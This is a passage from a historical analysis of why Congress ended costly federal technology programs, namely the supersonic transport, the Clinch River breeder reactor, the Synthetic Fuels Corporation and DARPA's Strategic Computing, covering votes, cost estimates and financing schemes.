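On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217 to 204 to strike funding for the supersonic transport, then confirmed the decision 215 to 204, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate followed on March 24, 51 to 46. Nixon had telephoned undecided members of both chambers, with little effect. He lost 17 Republican senators and almost half of the House Republicans, according to Time's *How the SST Died*, which called the defeat as sharp a rebuke as the Senate's rejection of two of his Supreme Court nominees.

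On May 12 the House voted to use the money set aside for closing the supersonic transport program to continue it instead, and the Senate Appropriations Committee agreed. Estimates of the cost of finishing the prototypes ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. On May 19 the full Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

Congress then repaid Boeing $52.1 million and General Electric $33.2 million for their share of the contract costs. In July it also agreed to return the airlines' $58.5 million, although their contracts barred refunds under any circumstances. The private share of the cost had fallen from 25 percent to 10 percent and then to almost nothing. Backers tried to continue the project with private money, but Bugos found that the airlines, manufacturers and banks showed too little interest.

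### A reactor to make its own fuel

An ordinary nuclear reactor gets most of its energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor also uses the far more common uranium-238. Neutrons turn it into plutonium-239, which is also a fuel, and a breeder can make more plutonium than it burns. One supporter estimated that this would yield about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium. To use the new fuel, plant operators have to separate the plutonium chemically, and a government or terrorist group could make a bomb from separated plutonium.

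Congress authorized a demonstration breeder reactor in 1970, when uranium looked likely to run short. Planners expected electricity demand to keep growing 7 percent a year and the country to have more than 1,000 new nuclear plants by 2000. Demand growth then fell below 3 percent a year, and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) reported estimates that breeders would break even only if uranium cost between $120 and $280 a pound in 1980 dollars. The Energy Department expected it to cost $48 in 1995. The Congressional Research Service thought it quite unlikely that breeders would be economic before 2020.

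The original law had limited federal assistance to half of the plant's capital cost. A group of electric utilities pledged $257 million and did not raise the pledge as the cost grew. Congress removed the 50 percent limit in late 1975. Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming and others gave the estimates below in the October 1983 debate (Congressional Record, 1983). The last column shows the pledge, without interest, as a share of each estimate.

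| Date of estimate | Estimated total cost | Utilities' pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $0.7 billion | 37% |
| August 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| 1975 | $1.9 billion | 14% |
| April 1977 | $2.2 billion | 12% |
| December 1980 | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| 1983 | $4.0 billion | 6% |

Critics thought even the highest of these cost estimates was too low. GAO calculated in 1982 that finishing the Clinch River plant might cost another $7.5 billion. More than half of this was interest on government borrowing, which the Energy Department's figures left out.

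Delay also made the plant more expensive. James McClure of Idaho, who led its defense in the Senate, said that federal indecision had added hundreds of millions of dollars to its cost. He was partly right, but the estimate had already tripled by 1977, before any president had tried to stop the project.

### Carter's attempts to stop it

Jimmy Carter set out to end Clinch River in 1977. According to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), he argued that it would encourage other countries to use plutonium, that the country had less need for commercial breeders than planners had thought, and that the design was obsolete, too small and too expensive. In November 1977 he vetoed an authorization bill that included the project. The project continued because Congress kept appropriating money for it, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 prevented Carter from simply refusing to spend it.

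In the resulting stalemate, the government paid for designs and equipment but could not start building. In The American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter complained that he was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a plant he considered premature and unnecessary.

Reagan wanted to finish the plant and asked for $254 million for fiscal 1982, although he was cutting many other domestic programs. The House Science and Technology Committee voted 22 to 18 against him in May 1981. In the Senate, supporters blocked an attempt to halve the project's funding by 48 to 46, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981), an entry in the voting scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. In September 1982, twelve years after the first authorization, workers began clearing the site. That December the House voted to end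 the funding, but the Senate restored it by 49 to 48.

### Why it lasted so long

By 1983 manufacturers had made more than 70 percent of the plant's hardware, although almost nothing stood on the site. Most of the spending had therefore gone to factories and design offices, some of them far from Tennessee. The Breeder Reactor Corporation, which organized the utilities' contribution, represented 753 electric systems around the country. Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican who led the opposition, said the plant's supporters included senators from states where companies were making its components. Unions wanted the jobs, and McClure's list of supporting organizations included more than a dozen unions and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

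The administration was still using contracts to win votes in the last weeks. In October 1983 the Energy Department offered to reserve $100 million of the work for minority-owned firms, which had received $1.6 million of the $1.6 billion spent until then. Mervyn Dymally, a Black congressman from California, was asking for $150 million, and one of his aides promised that a larger sum would improve the attitude of many Black members.

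Contracts gave the reactor solid support, but they cannot explain every vote. In 1983, both senators from Pennsylvania, where the plant's main reactor contractor, Westinghouse, was based, voted to keep it. So did both senators from Washington State, which had a smaller test reactor of the same type. California firms also had work on the plant, but both of the state's senators voted to end it.

Clinch River's narrowest victories owed a great deal to Howard Baker of Tennessee, who became Senate majority leader in 1981. Proxmire, who by then was fighting the reactor too, said it would have lost by big margins long before without Baker's support. Stopgap spending laws also helped Baker and his allies. In the fall of 1982 the House continued all programs at existing levels and allowed no amendments, so opponents had to wait until December for a vote.

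### The financing plan and the vote of 1983

In December 1982, as a condition of further funding, Congress told the Energy Department to "vigorously explore" ways to get more private money for the Clinch River reactor. The department responded in August 1983 with a plan under which Congress would provide $1.5 billion at once and would not have to vote on the project again. Private participants would provide the remaining $1 billion the plant needed.

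Little of that $1 billion was new money at risk. About $175 million was the unpaid part of the utilities' old pledge, with interest. Another $150 million would come from investors, who would receive tax benefits and a federal promise of repayment with interest if the government did not finish the plant. The remaining $675 million was a short-term loan, which the plant's owners would repay by selling about $1 billion of bonds in 1990. Taxpayers would cover any shortfall if the plant's electricity sales did not pay off the bonds. The government would also have to run the plant for 30 years instead of 5, and Humphrey estimated that it would need two more plants, at about $1 billion each, to process the fuel.

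CBO compared this plan with paying for the reactor through an ordinary appropriation. The private money would save the Treasury $666 million through 1990. But for the next three decades the electricity revenue would go to bondholders, and investors would take tax deductions, which together would add $2.6 billion to federal deficits. CBO found that, in present value, the plan would cost taxpayers $248 million more. Supporters disputed the figure, and when one suggested in the debate that CBO no longer stood by it, Humphrey telephoned the office, which said it still did.

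The utility task force that designed the plan conceded in June 1983 that "no venture capital is available for investments perceived to involve high risk" and modest returns. Instead of finding investors willing to risk their money on the breeder, the department had found a way to pay investors without exposing them to that risk.

On October 26, 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 to reject the $1.5 billion for the Clinch River reactor. The House had provided nothing for the project in the same bill, so its supporters had needed to win the Senate vote. Thirty-three Democrats and 23 Republicans voted against the reactor, and 10 Democrats and 30 Republicans voted for it. About $1.6 billion had gone into it, including $150 million from the utilities, and senators heard that closing it down could cost another $500 million. Baker accepted the defeat but said, "One of these days, I think we shall regret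 not having an entry".

### Environmentalists and budget cutters

Each project lost to an alliance whose members disagreed about almost everything else. Shurcliff's league opposed the supersonic transport because of its noise, and Friedman opposed it because of the subsidy. The conservative Heritage Foundation and a taxpayers' group fought Clinch River alongside environmental organizations that opposed all nuclear power. Humphrey opposed the reactor but supported nuclear power, and he wanted to continue the government's other breeder research, which was larger than Clinch River. He told fellow conservatives, "you do not have to support everything radioactive".

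The alliance over Clinch River formed only after Reagan took office. Humphrey said that he and most conservatives had once supported the plant out of general loyalty to nuclear power, and that under Carter a vote against it would have been a vote for Carter's policy. Once a Republican president was cutting other programs, the reactor became an awkward exception. Science also reported talk that some conservatives wanted to punish Baker for supporting a tax increase in 1982, though one of Humphrey's aides denied that this was the motive. The alliance soon opposed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation as well.

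Neither the economic critics nor the environmentalists had been able to stop the programs alone. Economists had doubted the SST since 1963, and Shurcliff had campaigned against it since 1967, yet Congress approved it by wide margins in 1969. Environmental lawyers won a court order against work at Clinch River, but an appeals court overruled it. In both cases the winning argument was about money, which members of Congress who disliked environmentalists could accept. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Environmental groups organized the opposition and drew the attention of voters, who would otherwise have had little reason to notice one line of a spending bill.

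The intended customers' reluctance to pay made both projects hard to defend economically. The airlines had large bills for the 747 and other new jets, and they put little of their own money into the SST. The utilities did not raise their pledge from the early 1970s as the reactor's cost rose almost sixfold. Private firms often avoid research that benefits everyone, but the caution of these companies was more telling because they would have used the product and knew its market better than the agencies did. The economists Cohen and Noll later counted both projects among the failures of federal efforts to commercialize technology.

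### What became of the defenders' arguments

The warnings about job losses came true first. The end of the SST led to 7,500 layoffs and deepened the recession that Seattle called the "Boeing Bust", according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. Boeing recovered by selling subsonic jets, including the 747.

Defenders of the SST had warned of foreign competition, but it did not take the form they expected. The Transportation Department had predicted that the country's balance of payments would be $72 billion worse by 1990 without an American SST. But only the national carriers of Britain and France bought the Concorde, and they flew 14 of them and retired the last in 2003. Noise rules kept the Concorde from flying supersonically over the United States. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing's serious competition came from Europe's Airbus,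 which also had government money but built subsonic planes with low running costs. In 1976 the head of the FAA still expected an American supersonic airliner by 1995, but none has entered service.

Reagan's case for Clinch River rested on energy security. Ten years after the 1973 oil embargo, he wrote to McClure that finishing the plant would cost about as much as eight days of imported oil. The comparison was misleading because the reactor would have produced electricity, and by 1983 the country used little oil to generate electricity. The expected uranium shortage did not occur. Uranium prices stayed low through the 1980s and 1990s, and ordinary reactors had no trouble getting fuel.

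Daniel Evans, a Republican senator from Washington State, made the less common argument in the 1983 debate that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet substantially during the next century and that the country needed an alternative. He was right about the warming. But ordinary reactors also produce electricity without burning fossil fuels, so his argument supported building more of them. A breeder would have offered a further benefit only if uranium had become scarce.

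Other countries built the kind of reactor Baker wanted. Germany finished its breeder at Kalkar but never switched it on. France closed its large one, Superphénix, in the late 1990s after years of breakdowns and protests. Russia has run a plutonium-capable breeder since 1980 and later added a larger one, but it, too, still gets most of its nuclear power from ordinary reactors.

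## The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 to 1986

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body, in 1980 to help companies make substitutes for oil and natural gas, mainly from coal, tar sands and oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. The Iranian revolution of 1979 had just set off the second oil shock in six years, and most forecasters expected oil prices to keep rising. Prices fell instead, and Congress abolished the corporation in December 1985, although its founding law seemed to guarantee that it would last until at least September 1992.

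### The law of 1980

The U.S. Congress' *Energy Security Act* (1980) set a national goal of producing at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Gas and other products counted by the amount of crude oil they could replace. Private sponsors would build and own most of the plants, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation would carry part of their risk. It had to prefer guarantees and purchase agreements to direct loans, and direct loans to joint ventures. It could not give any one company more than 15 percent of its aid.

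The law allowed for up to $88 billion over twelve years. Hans Landsberg, of the research institute Resources for the Future, wrote in the institute's magazine, *Resources*, in 1986 that the figure rested on rough estimates of what a tax on oil companies' windfall profits would raise, and that the tax law never set the money aside. The House had first passed a $3 billion program, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985). The Senate enlarged it, and the House went along with an election approaching.

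Just under $20 billion was available at first. Part of it went to the Energy Department, which made the earliest awards while the corporation was still organizing itself. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1981), a brief that the Congressional Research Service updated in 1983, puts the corporation's own share at $14.9 billion: $6 billion at once, $6.2 billion in mid-1982 and $2.7 billion that the department had not used. A further $68 billion depended on Congress approving a long-term strategy and then appropriating the money, and Congress did neither.

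### Ten plants by 1987

Landsberg called the first target "wholly unrealistic" and described a single plant to show why. A plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, occupy perhaps a square mile and employ about 4,000 people. It would use some 7 million tons of coal a year, as much as a very large power station. The process would probably need temperatures above 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit and pressures of 3,000 pounds per square inch. No one in the United States had built such a plant, and nobody knew enough about its effects on the environment.

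The 1987 production target required ten synthetic fuel plants running at full capacity, and the 1992 target required forty. The first ten would have cost $35 billion to $45 billion, two to three times the corporation's funds, and their sponsors would have had to find acceptable sites almost immediately.

The schedule was just as implausible. Rothberg expected a project to take five to seven years after receiving aid to reach full production and yield reliable information. The corporation did not formally begin operating until February 1982, and its seven-member board was not complete until that August. Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

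In July 1984 GAO reported in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Progress in Aiding Synthetic Fuels Development* that the corporation had signed contracts for two projects with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day, about 2 percent of the target. It planned to use up to $14.8 billion, nearly all its money, to support about 12 projects in all. Together they would produce 132,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the target.

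The board saw the problem with the production target early, and in February 1982 it decided to support a variety of technologies in the hope that private companies would copy the ones that worked. But the target stayed in the law until late 1984, and until then critics could easily use it to measure the corporation's failure.

### What a price guarantee costs when oil gets cheaper

Oil prices began to weaken in mid-1982. According to Heritage, forecasters in the Carter years commonly expected oil to cost about $115 a barrel by 1990, before adjusting for inflation. By 1985 many analysts expected less than $50. A recent estimate put the cost of making synthetic fuel at $92 a barrel.

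To see how a price guarantee works when market prices fall, suppose the corporation guarantees $92 a barrel to a plant that produces 10,000 barrels a day, or 3.65 million a year. It caps its total payments at $620 million, the amount it promised to a Dow Chemical project in Louisiana.

| Market price per barrel | Government pays per barrel | Government pays per year | Time until the $620 million runs out |
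|---|---|---|---|
| $115 | $0 | $0 | never |
| $80 | $12 | $44 million | 14 years |
| $50 | $42 | $153 million | 4 years |
| $30 | $62 | $226 million | less than 3 years |

With oil at $80 a barrel, the guarantee protects the sponsor for 14 years while it recovers its investment. At $30, the government pays five times as much each year and the guarantee runs out before the end of the third year, leaving the sponsor to sell fuel for $30 a barrel that costs $92 to make. A lower oil price therefore makes the guarantee cost the government more each year while reducing its value to a company deciding whether to build.

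Many companies decided not to build synthetic fuel plants. Exxon gave up the Colony shale project in Colorado in May 1982, and by February 1983 Rothberg counted about eight major projects that sponsors had suspended or delayed within a year. Each withdrawal reduced the government's risk, since a price guarantee pays nothing until a plant produces fuel. If companies had met the target of 500,000 barrels a day under the $92 guarantee while oil sold for $50, the government would have owed $7.7 billion a year and used up the corporation's $14.9 billion in less than two years.

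A loan guarantee carries the opposite risk, since the government pays nothing while the sponsor stays with the project but may have to repay the whole loan if the sponsor leaves.

### Who backed which plant

The corporation and the Energy Department each made awards, and the most expensive failure was a project the department had backed. The table shows where the main projects stood in early 1986. The first four entries are based on Landsberg's account and the Colony entry on Rothberg's.

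| Project | Product | Agency that made the award | Award | Result by early 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, burned to make electricity | Synthetic Fuels Corporation | $120 million price guarantee | Running since spring 1984 |
| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | Synthetic Fuels Corporation | $620 million price guarantee | Under construction |
| Unocal, Colorado | Oil from shale | Energy Department | $400 million price guarantee | Technical faults kept it from performing |
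| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal | Energy Department | Guarantee of a $1.5 billion loan | Sponsors defaulted |
| Colony, Colorado | Oil from shale | Energy Department | $1.1 billion loan guarantee | Suspended, guarantee cancelled |

In 1982 the corporation took over administering the Unocal award, which it had not made itself. It also wanted to give the company, then called Union Oil, another $2.7 billion. GAO's legal opinion *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1984) found that the additional aid would exceed the limit in the 1980 law.

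Cool Water was the smallest award in the table and, by Landsberg's account, the most successful. The guarantee equaled just under half the cost of the plant, which appeared to work well and cause acceptable levels of pollution.

The Great Plains plant also worked technically. Five energy companies sponsored the $2.1 billion plant, which turned low-grade coal into a substitute for natural gas and reached commercial production in late 1984. The Department of Energy had offered to guarantee up to $2 billion in loans, and the sponsors borrowed about $1.5 billion of that. But gas prices had fallen along with oil prices. In June 1985 the sponsors were getting about $5.80 per thousand cubic feet under an arrangement with the department, while the market price was below $3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Abolish Synfuels Corp*.

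The sponsors had been threatening to leave for more than a year, and in 1984 the corporation responded with a letter of intent for a further $790 million. In June 1985 its directors dropped the idea of lending the project $850 million and tried to negotiate a new price guarantee instead. The plan failed because the Energy Department refused to restructure its loan guarantee, and the sponsors abandoned the plant. Loans had paid for about 70 percent of it, so most of the loss fell on the department, which now owned a plant that could not cover its costs.

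### A board without a quorum

Reagan inherited the corporation from Carter, and in his first years neither asked for more money for it nor tried to close it. In May 1984 he asked Congress to take back $9.5 billion, about two-thirds of what it had left, and to impose a market test that would probably have eliminated nine of the ten projects under consideration.

By then the corporation could not approve awards because its president, Victor Thompson, had resigned, leaving the board without a quorum. A few days after he resigned, its ethics officer referred him to the Justice Department over allegations that his private dealings had overlapped with the corporation's work. The White House said it would appoint no new directors unless Congress agreed to the cuts, according to The Press' *Mr Reagan wants to slash synfuels budget* (1984).

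The vacancies came at a bad time for the corporation because most of its money was not yet legally committed. It had signed letters of intent with several sponsors, but GAO (1984) had advised in February that it should not reserve funds on the basis of these letters, so Congress could still rescind the money. If the corporation had carried out its plan to commit up to $14.8 billion by early 1985, Congress would have had little to rescind.

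In July 1984 the House voted 261 to 148 against a debate rule that would have barred amendments to cut the corporation's funding. Silvio Conte and Howard Wolpe then proposed a $10 billion cut, but on August 2 the House voted 236 to 177 to limit it to $5 billion. The synthetic fuels industry accepted a similar cut in the Senate. Bill Bradley and Don Nickles tried to raise that cut to $9 billion, but their amendment lost 37 to 60 on October 3. The administration opposed the amendment, although it had asked for a $9.5 billion cut in May.

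Accounts differ on how much Congress finally cut from the corporation's authority. The League of Conservation Voters' *Cutting Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies II* (1984) gives the precise figure as $5.375 billion out of a remaining $13.3 billion, or 40 percent. The league's other scorecards round it to $5.4 billion or $5.5 billion. The figures of $5 billion, $9 billion, $9.5 billion and $10 billion come from proposals. Landsberg wrote that Congress cut the authority by "nearly half", so he may have started from a different total.

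### The votes of 1985

The corporation regained a working board, but its opponents returned the next year with a bill to abolish it. The bill's preamble cited excessive spending on staff and administration and delays in getting plants into production. The corporation was slow, but the charge of excessive spending is harder to support, at least for the early years. It had spent only $18.6 million on administration by the fall of 1982 and expected to use less than half of its authorized budget for 1983.

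In June 1985 a House subcommittee approved, by voice vote, a bill to abolish the corporation. "It is time to cut our losses," said Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who sponsored it. John Dingell, the chairman of the full committee, joined the effort for the first time. Jim Wright, the House majority leader, had defeated earlier attempts, and the Senate still opposed abolition. The bill did not become law, and the decisive fight was over the Interior Department's spending bill, which also covered the corporation.

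| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes | No | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | House | Adopt a Republican budget that would, among much else, eliminate the corporation | 102 | 329 | Budget defeated |
| July 24, 1985 | House | Adopt a rule for debate that would block an amendment cutting all but $500 million of the corporation's $7.5 billion | 179 | 251 | Members free to offer the cut |
| October 31, 1985 | Senate | Kill Howard Metzenbaum's amendment making the same cut | 41 | 58 | Amendment survived |
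| December 17, 1985 | House | Pass a two-day stopgap spending law that barred the corporation from using funds | 334 | 74 | Passed |

The votes in July and October are the best evidence of what members thought of the corporation, because the May and December votes also involved other issues. The May budget, which the Los Angeles Times' *The House* described, included a freeze on Social Security increases and deep cuts to Amtrak. The December vote, in Voteview's records, was about keeping the whole government open, though it also denied the corporation the protection that a stopgap law usually provides.

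In October 1984 only 37 senators voted to take $9 billion from the corporation, which would have left it $4.3 billion. Thirteen months later, 58 voted against killing an amendment that would have left it $500 million. The League of Conservation Voters' *Synfuels* (1985) notes that environmentalists and fiscal conservatives worked together, as they had against Clinch River, but the alliance was already in place in 1984. By late 1985, Congress was more worried about the deficit, and few companies still had projects to defend. The Great Plains sponsors had also defaulted between the House vote in July and the Senate vote in October.

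Clinch River had survived much longer because its contracts were spread across the country. The corporation had far more money but had put little of it into construction. Its guarantees to Cool Water and Dow totaled $740 million, about 5 percent of the $14.9 billion. This caution protected taxpayers, but it left the corporation with few allies.

Congress decided to close the corporation in December 1985 because oil prices had fallen gradually for three years and forecasters expected synthetic fuel to remain uncompetitive for a long time. Oil still sold for more than $25 a barrel that month. By the following summer, when the corporation was already closing, the price had fallen by more than half.

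### The two laws that closed it

On December 19, 1985, Reagan signed a full-year appropriations law that cancelled the corporation's remaining funding and required it to close. According to Landsberg, it closed in mid-April 1986.

A deficit-reduction law repeated the order on April 7, 1986. The House and Senate had been sending the bill back and forth since the previous fall, and *House Vote #499 in 1986* shows the House agreeing on March 20, by 230 to 154, to the fifth in a chain of amendments to amendments. Because of the delay, parts of the text were out of date when it became law. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* preserves its title, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation Act of 1985, and its instruction that the government's personnel office settle the employees' pay entitlements by February 1, 1986, two months before enactment.

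The statute ended new awards at once. It gave the directors 60 days to leave and the corporation 120 days to shut down, and it put the Secretary of the Treasury in charge of what remained. It did not "impair or alter" any binding award the corporation had already made.

### Why "in no event" did not bind Congress

The 1980 law set the corporation to close on September 30, 1997. The president could close it earlier by executive order, on the board's recommendation, "but in no event prior to September 30, 1992." Landsberg quoted this clause with some irony in 1986, since the corporation had lasted less than six years.

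The clause limited only the president's power to issue an executive order. It did not mention Congress, which could repeal the whole law as it could any other. Even a clause that tried to bind Congress would have failed, because one Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing an ordinary statute. The corporation's only real protection was that abolishing it required a new law. A bill to do so was already before the Senate in early 1983, but ending the corporation took almost three more years.

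The clause was also a weak restraint on the president, its intended target. Reagan could not dissolve the corporation, but he could refuse to nominate directors, and without a quorum on its board the corporation could not spend its money.

The sponsors' contracts were much better protected than the corporation itself. Congress closed the corporation before the end of its minimum life but ordered the Treasury to honor the awards. Heritage, which wanted no more money for commercial plants, had also argued that the government should keep its promises to companies that had relied on them when investing. Breaking a signed contract would have exposed the government to claims for damages, while nobody could sue over the corporation's early closure.

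### Whether abolition was a mistake

Heritage mainly objected that Congress had told the corporation to finance commercial plants when there was no commercial market for their product, so better managers could not have saved it. Heritage also pointed to a rule that sponsors had to be unable to get credit elsewhere, which left the corporation to choose among projects that private lenders did not think worth financing.

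Cohen and Noll also listed the synthetic fuels program as a failure. They argued that Congress tends to favor large, visible plants over research because plants bring jobs to particular places and promise quick results. This fits the program's start, when a $3 billion House plan grew to $88 billion with a deadline seven years away. It explains the program's end less well. Unbuilt plants employed few people, so by 1985 members of Congress had little to protect.

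Landsberg agreed with much of this criticism but thought that abolition "could prove unwise." In his view, the program should have aimed to learn how to make synthetic fuel, and the production target distorted it from the start. He also blamed the managers for behaving like investment bankers, judging applicants by their creditworthiness instead of by what could be learned from each project. He believed that oil would eventually run short and that conversion would get cheaper with experience. On that view, the difficult years since 1980 had at least produced knowledge that a better program could use.

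Heritage and Landsberg reached different conclusions, but both wanted to keep the option of synthetic fuel open. Heritage proposed doing so by spending modest sums to test processes at pilot scale. Metzenbaum's amendment would have left $500 million for a smaller program. Heritage and Landsberg disagreed mainly about whether the country could safely stop and begin again later. Landsberg feared that the failure would discredit any public role in the field, and he was largely right.

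Landsberg's economic forecast did not hold up as well. Oil stayed cheap for most of the next two decades. When it became expensive again in the 2000s, American companies responded mainly by drilling into shale formations that already contained liquid oil and gas, rather than by heating rock or converting coal. Keeping the corporation would probably have given the country experience with the wrong technology, though nobody could have known this in 1985. Landsberg's argument is stronger on program design: a program meant for learning would have been cheaper and easier to judge. Cool Water cost the corporation at most $120 million and answered the useful question of whether a power station could run cleanly on gas made from coal.

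### What outlived the corporation

The Treasury took over the price guarantees. The statute, as amended in 1990, let the Treasury renegotiate Unocal's shale oil contract only if the change would not increase the government's cost or risk. Unocal closed the plant in 1991.

Congress gave $400 million of the corporation's money to the Energy Department for a three-year program on cleaner ways to burn coal. The House had already included such a program in its Interior spending bill that summer, and Rep. Nick Rahall's *House Passes Interior Appropriation, Coal Industry Funds Included* (1985) shows that coal-state members were pleased. Landsberg thought counting it as support for synthetic fuel would take "some stretch of the imagination." The program had no production target and required companies to pay at least half the cost of each project. It ran well past its original three years, with five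 rounds of awards by 1993.

Great Plains was the largest surviving project. In January 1986 the Energy Department was running the plant and had found no buyer. The department still had a claan on four of the five former sponsors, which had contracted to buy the gas at what was now a very high price. In 1988 Basin Electric, a power cooperative based in North Dakota, bought the plant for $85 million and a share of future revenue. The plant was still operating in the 2020s. Since 2000 it has also piped carbon dioxide to Saskatchewan, where oil companies inject it underground to force out more crude.

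## Two federal computing programs, Strategic Computing and NSFNET

Two computing programs of the 1980s ended with almost no fight in Congress, unlike the supersonic airliner, the Clinch River reactor and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress stopped after years of close votes. The managers of Strategic Computing, a Defense Department effort to build intelligent machines, cut back its AI research, moved much of the rest into a newer program and let the original lapse in 1993. NSFNET was a computer network for universities and laboratories. The National Science Foundation (NSF) shut down the network's backbone in April 1995, after private companies had taken over its traffic.

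### A plan for thinking machines

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research that is too risky for the military services to fund. In the early 1980s Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office and had helped design the Internet's basic protocols, thought three technologies were ready for rapid progress: dense computer chips, parallel computers (in which many processors work on a problem at once) and AI software. He wanted to advance them together, because better chips would make possible faster computers, which could run better software.

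Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) gives the fullest account of what followed. DARPA commissioned the two historians and gave them unusual access to its people and files, but withdrew its funding before they finished the book. They describe a disagreement between Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that ran through the whole program. Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared research tools at the bottom, then chips, then computers, then AI, and expected useful machines to emerge at the top. Cooper had to get the money from Congress, which he thought would not pay for a "technology base", so he wanted military products with dates attached. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn considered this something of a fool's errand.

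DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan published in October 1983, kept the pyramid and added ten-year schedules for three demonstrations, one for each of the main military services. Japan had recently announced its own program to build intelligent computers, which helped Cooper sell the plan. He proposed spending about $600 million in the first phase.

The program eventually cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. The records do not show whether this was money obligated or money paid out. Secret funds moved into and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager thought they roughly cancelled out.

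### What the demonstrations achieved

The Army's project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a driverless reconnaissance machine. Under the 1983 plan it would travel 50 kilometers across open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, find its own route and report what it detected. To do this it needed an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. The system had to hold about 6,500 rules and apply rules at a rate of 7,000 a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision software needed computers hundreds of times faster than the ones available.

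The aerospace company Martin Marietta built an eight-wheeled vehicle the size of a small truck. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a paved road near Denver for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. It did better in later tests, but its vision system remained fragile. In the fall, when the sun was low, light glinting off pebbles in the road surface confused it. So did tree shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the pavement.

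Much of the trouble came from the schedule. Martin Marietta had to prepare for public demonstrations every few months, so it chose reliable commercial parts over the experimental computers and software the rest of the program was developing. DARPA was slow to hire the researchers whose work the vehicle was meant to use, and it did not sign the last three vision contracts until 1986, after two public demonstrations. Carnegie Mellon University, which had one of the earlier contracts, built its own experimental van so its researchers could test riskier ideas at low speed.

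The Air Force's Pilot's Associate was software meant to advise a fighter pilot on navigation, aircraft faults and tactics. DARPA chose two teams in February 1986, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, and the companies paid half the cost because they hoped to win contracts for the next fighter. Lockheed's system impressed the Air Force in March 1988. DARPA then told the team to stop experimenting and build something that could go into an existing aircraft, and it moved the project out of Strategic Computing. Officials called the final demonstration in 1992 an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who worked on it, considered it a failure. No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

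The Navy got the most from the program. In 1986 its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii began testing an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships and suggested which to assign to a task. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. The Navy kept it and built a larger planning system around it. A later tool for planning military transport helped move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. The tool's admirers said that this alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman report the claim without endorsing it, and nobody seems to have published the calculation behind it.

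### Budget cuts and a new director

The program never received the money in its plan. The table compares the original schedule with the amounts Roland and Shiman found.

| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Strategic Computing's first funding shortfall came mostly from DARPA's transfer of its work on chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster and more radiation-resistant material than silicon, to the office running Reagan's missile defense program. The Defense Department had already assigned most research on silicon chips to a separate effort, the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, so Strategic Computing lost much of its chip research at the start. Congress then cut military research and, in December 1985,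 passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to force down the deficit. Reagan exempted missile defense and military pay, which left larger cuts for everything else. DARPA's spending on parallel computers for 1986 fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within months.

Kahn and Cooper had both left in 1985. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, became the computing office's third director in just over two years. He thought DARPA's budget was too small to push a field in a direction it was not already going. He compared a good manager to a surfer waiting for a wave, and Strategic Computing to a swimmer fighting the current.

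Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle but that its methods worked on small problems and broke down on larger ones. He thought more money would not help until somebody had a better idea, and he compared the effort to trying to reach the Moon by rowing. Between 1987 and 1989 he cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million, and he ended the land vehicle project. But he raised the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's van, and he started a small program on neural networks, software loosely modeled on the brain that learns from examples instead of following written rules.

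The researchers Schwartz visited disagreed about whether he was fair. One at Carnegie Mellon said his group was "going to get an 'F' regardless". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him reasonably. Inside DARPA, Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects, fought the cuts with a list of more than 80 AI systems in use or in prototype. He persuaded Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, to restore much of the money for basic AI research in 1991. By then the agency had stopped promising a general-purpose thinking machine.

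Congress did not have to vote on these changes because Strategic Computing was part of a broader category of technology spending in the budget, and Schwartz treated its money and his office's ordinary research money as a single fund. Members who had supported work on intelligent machines in 1983 never had to decide whether to end it.

### Into High Performance Computing

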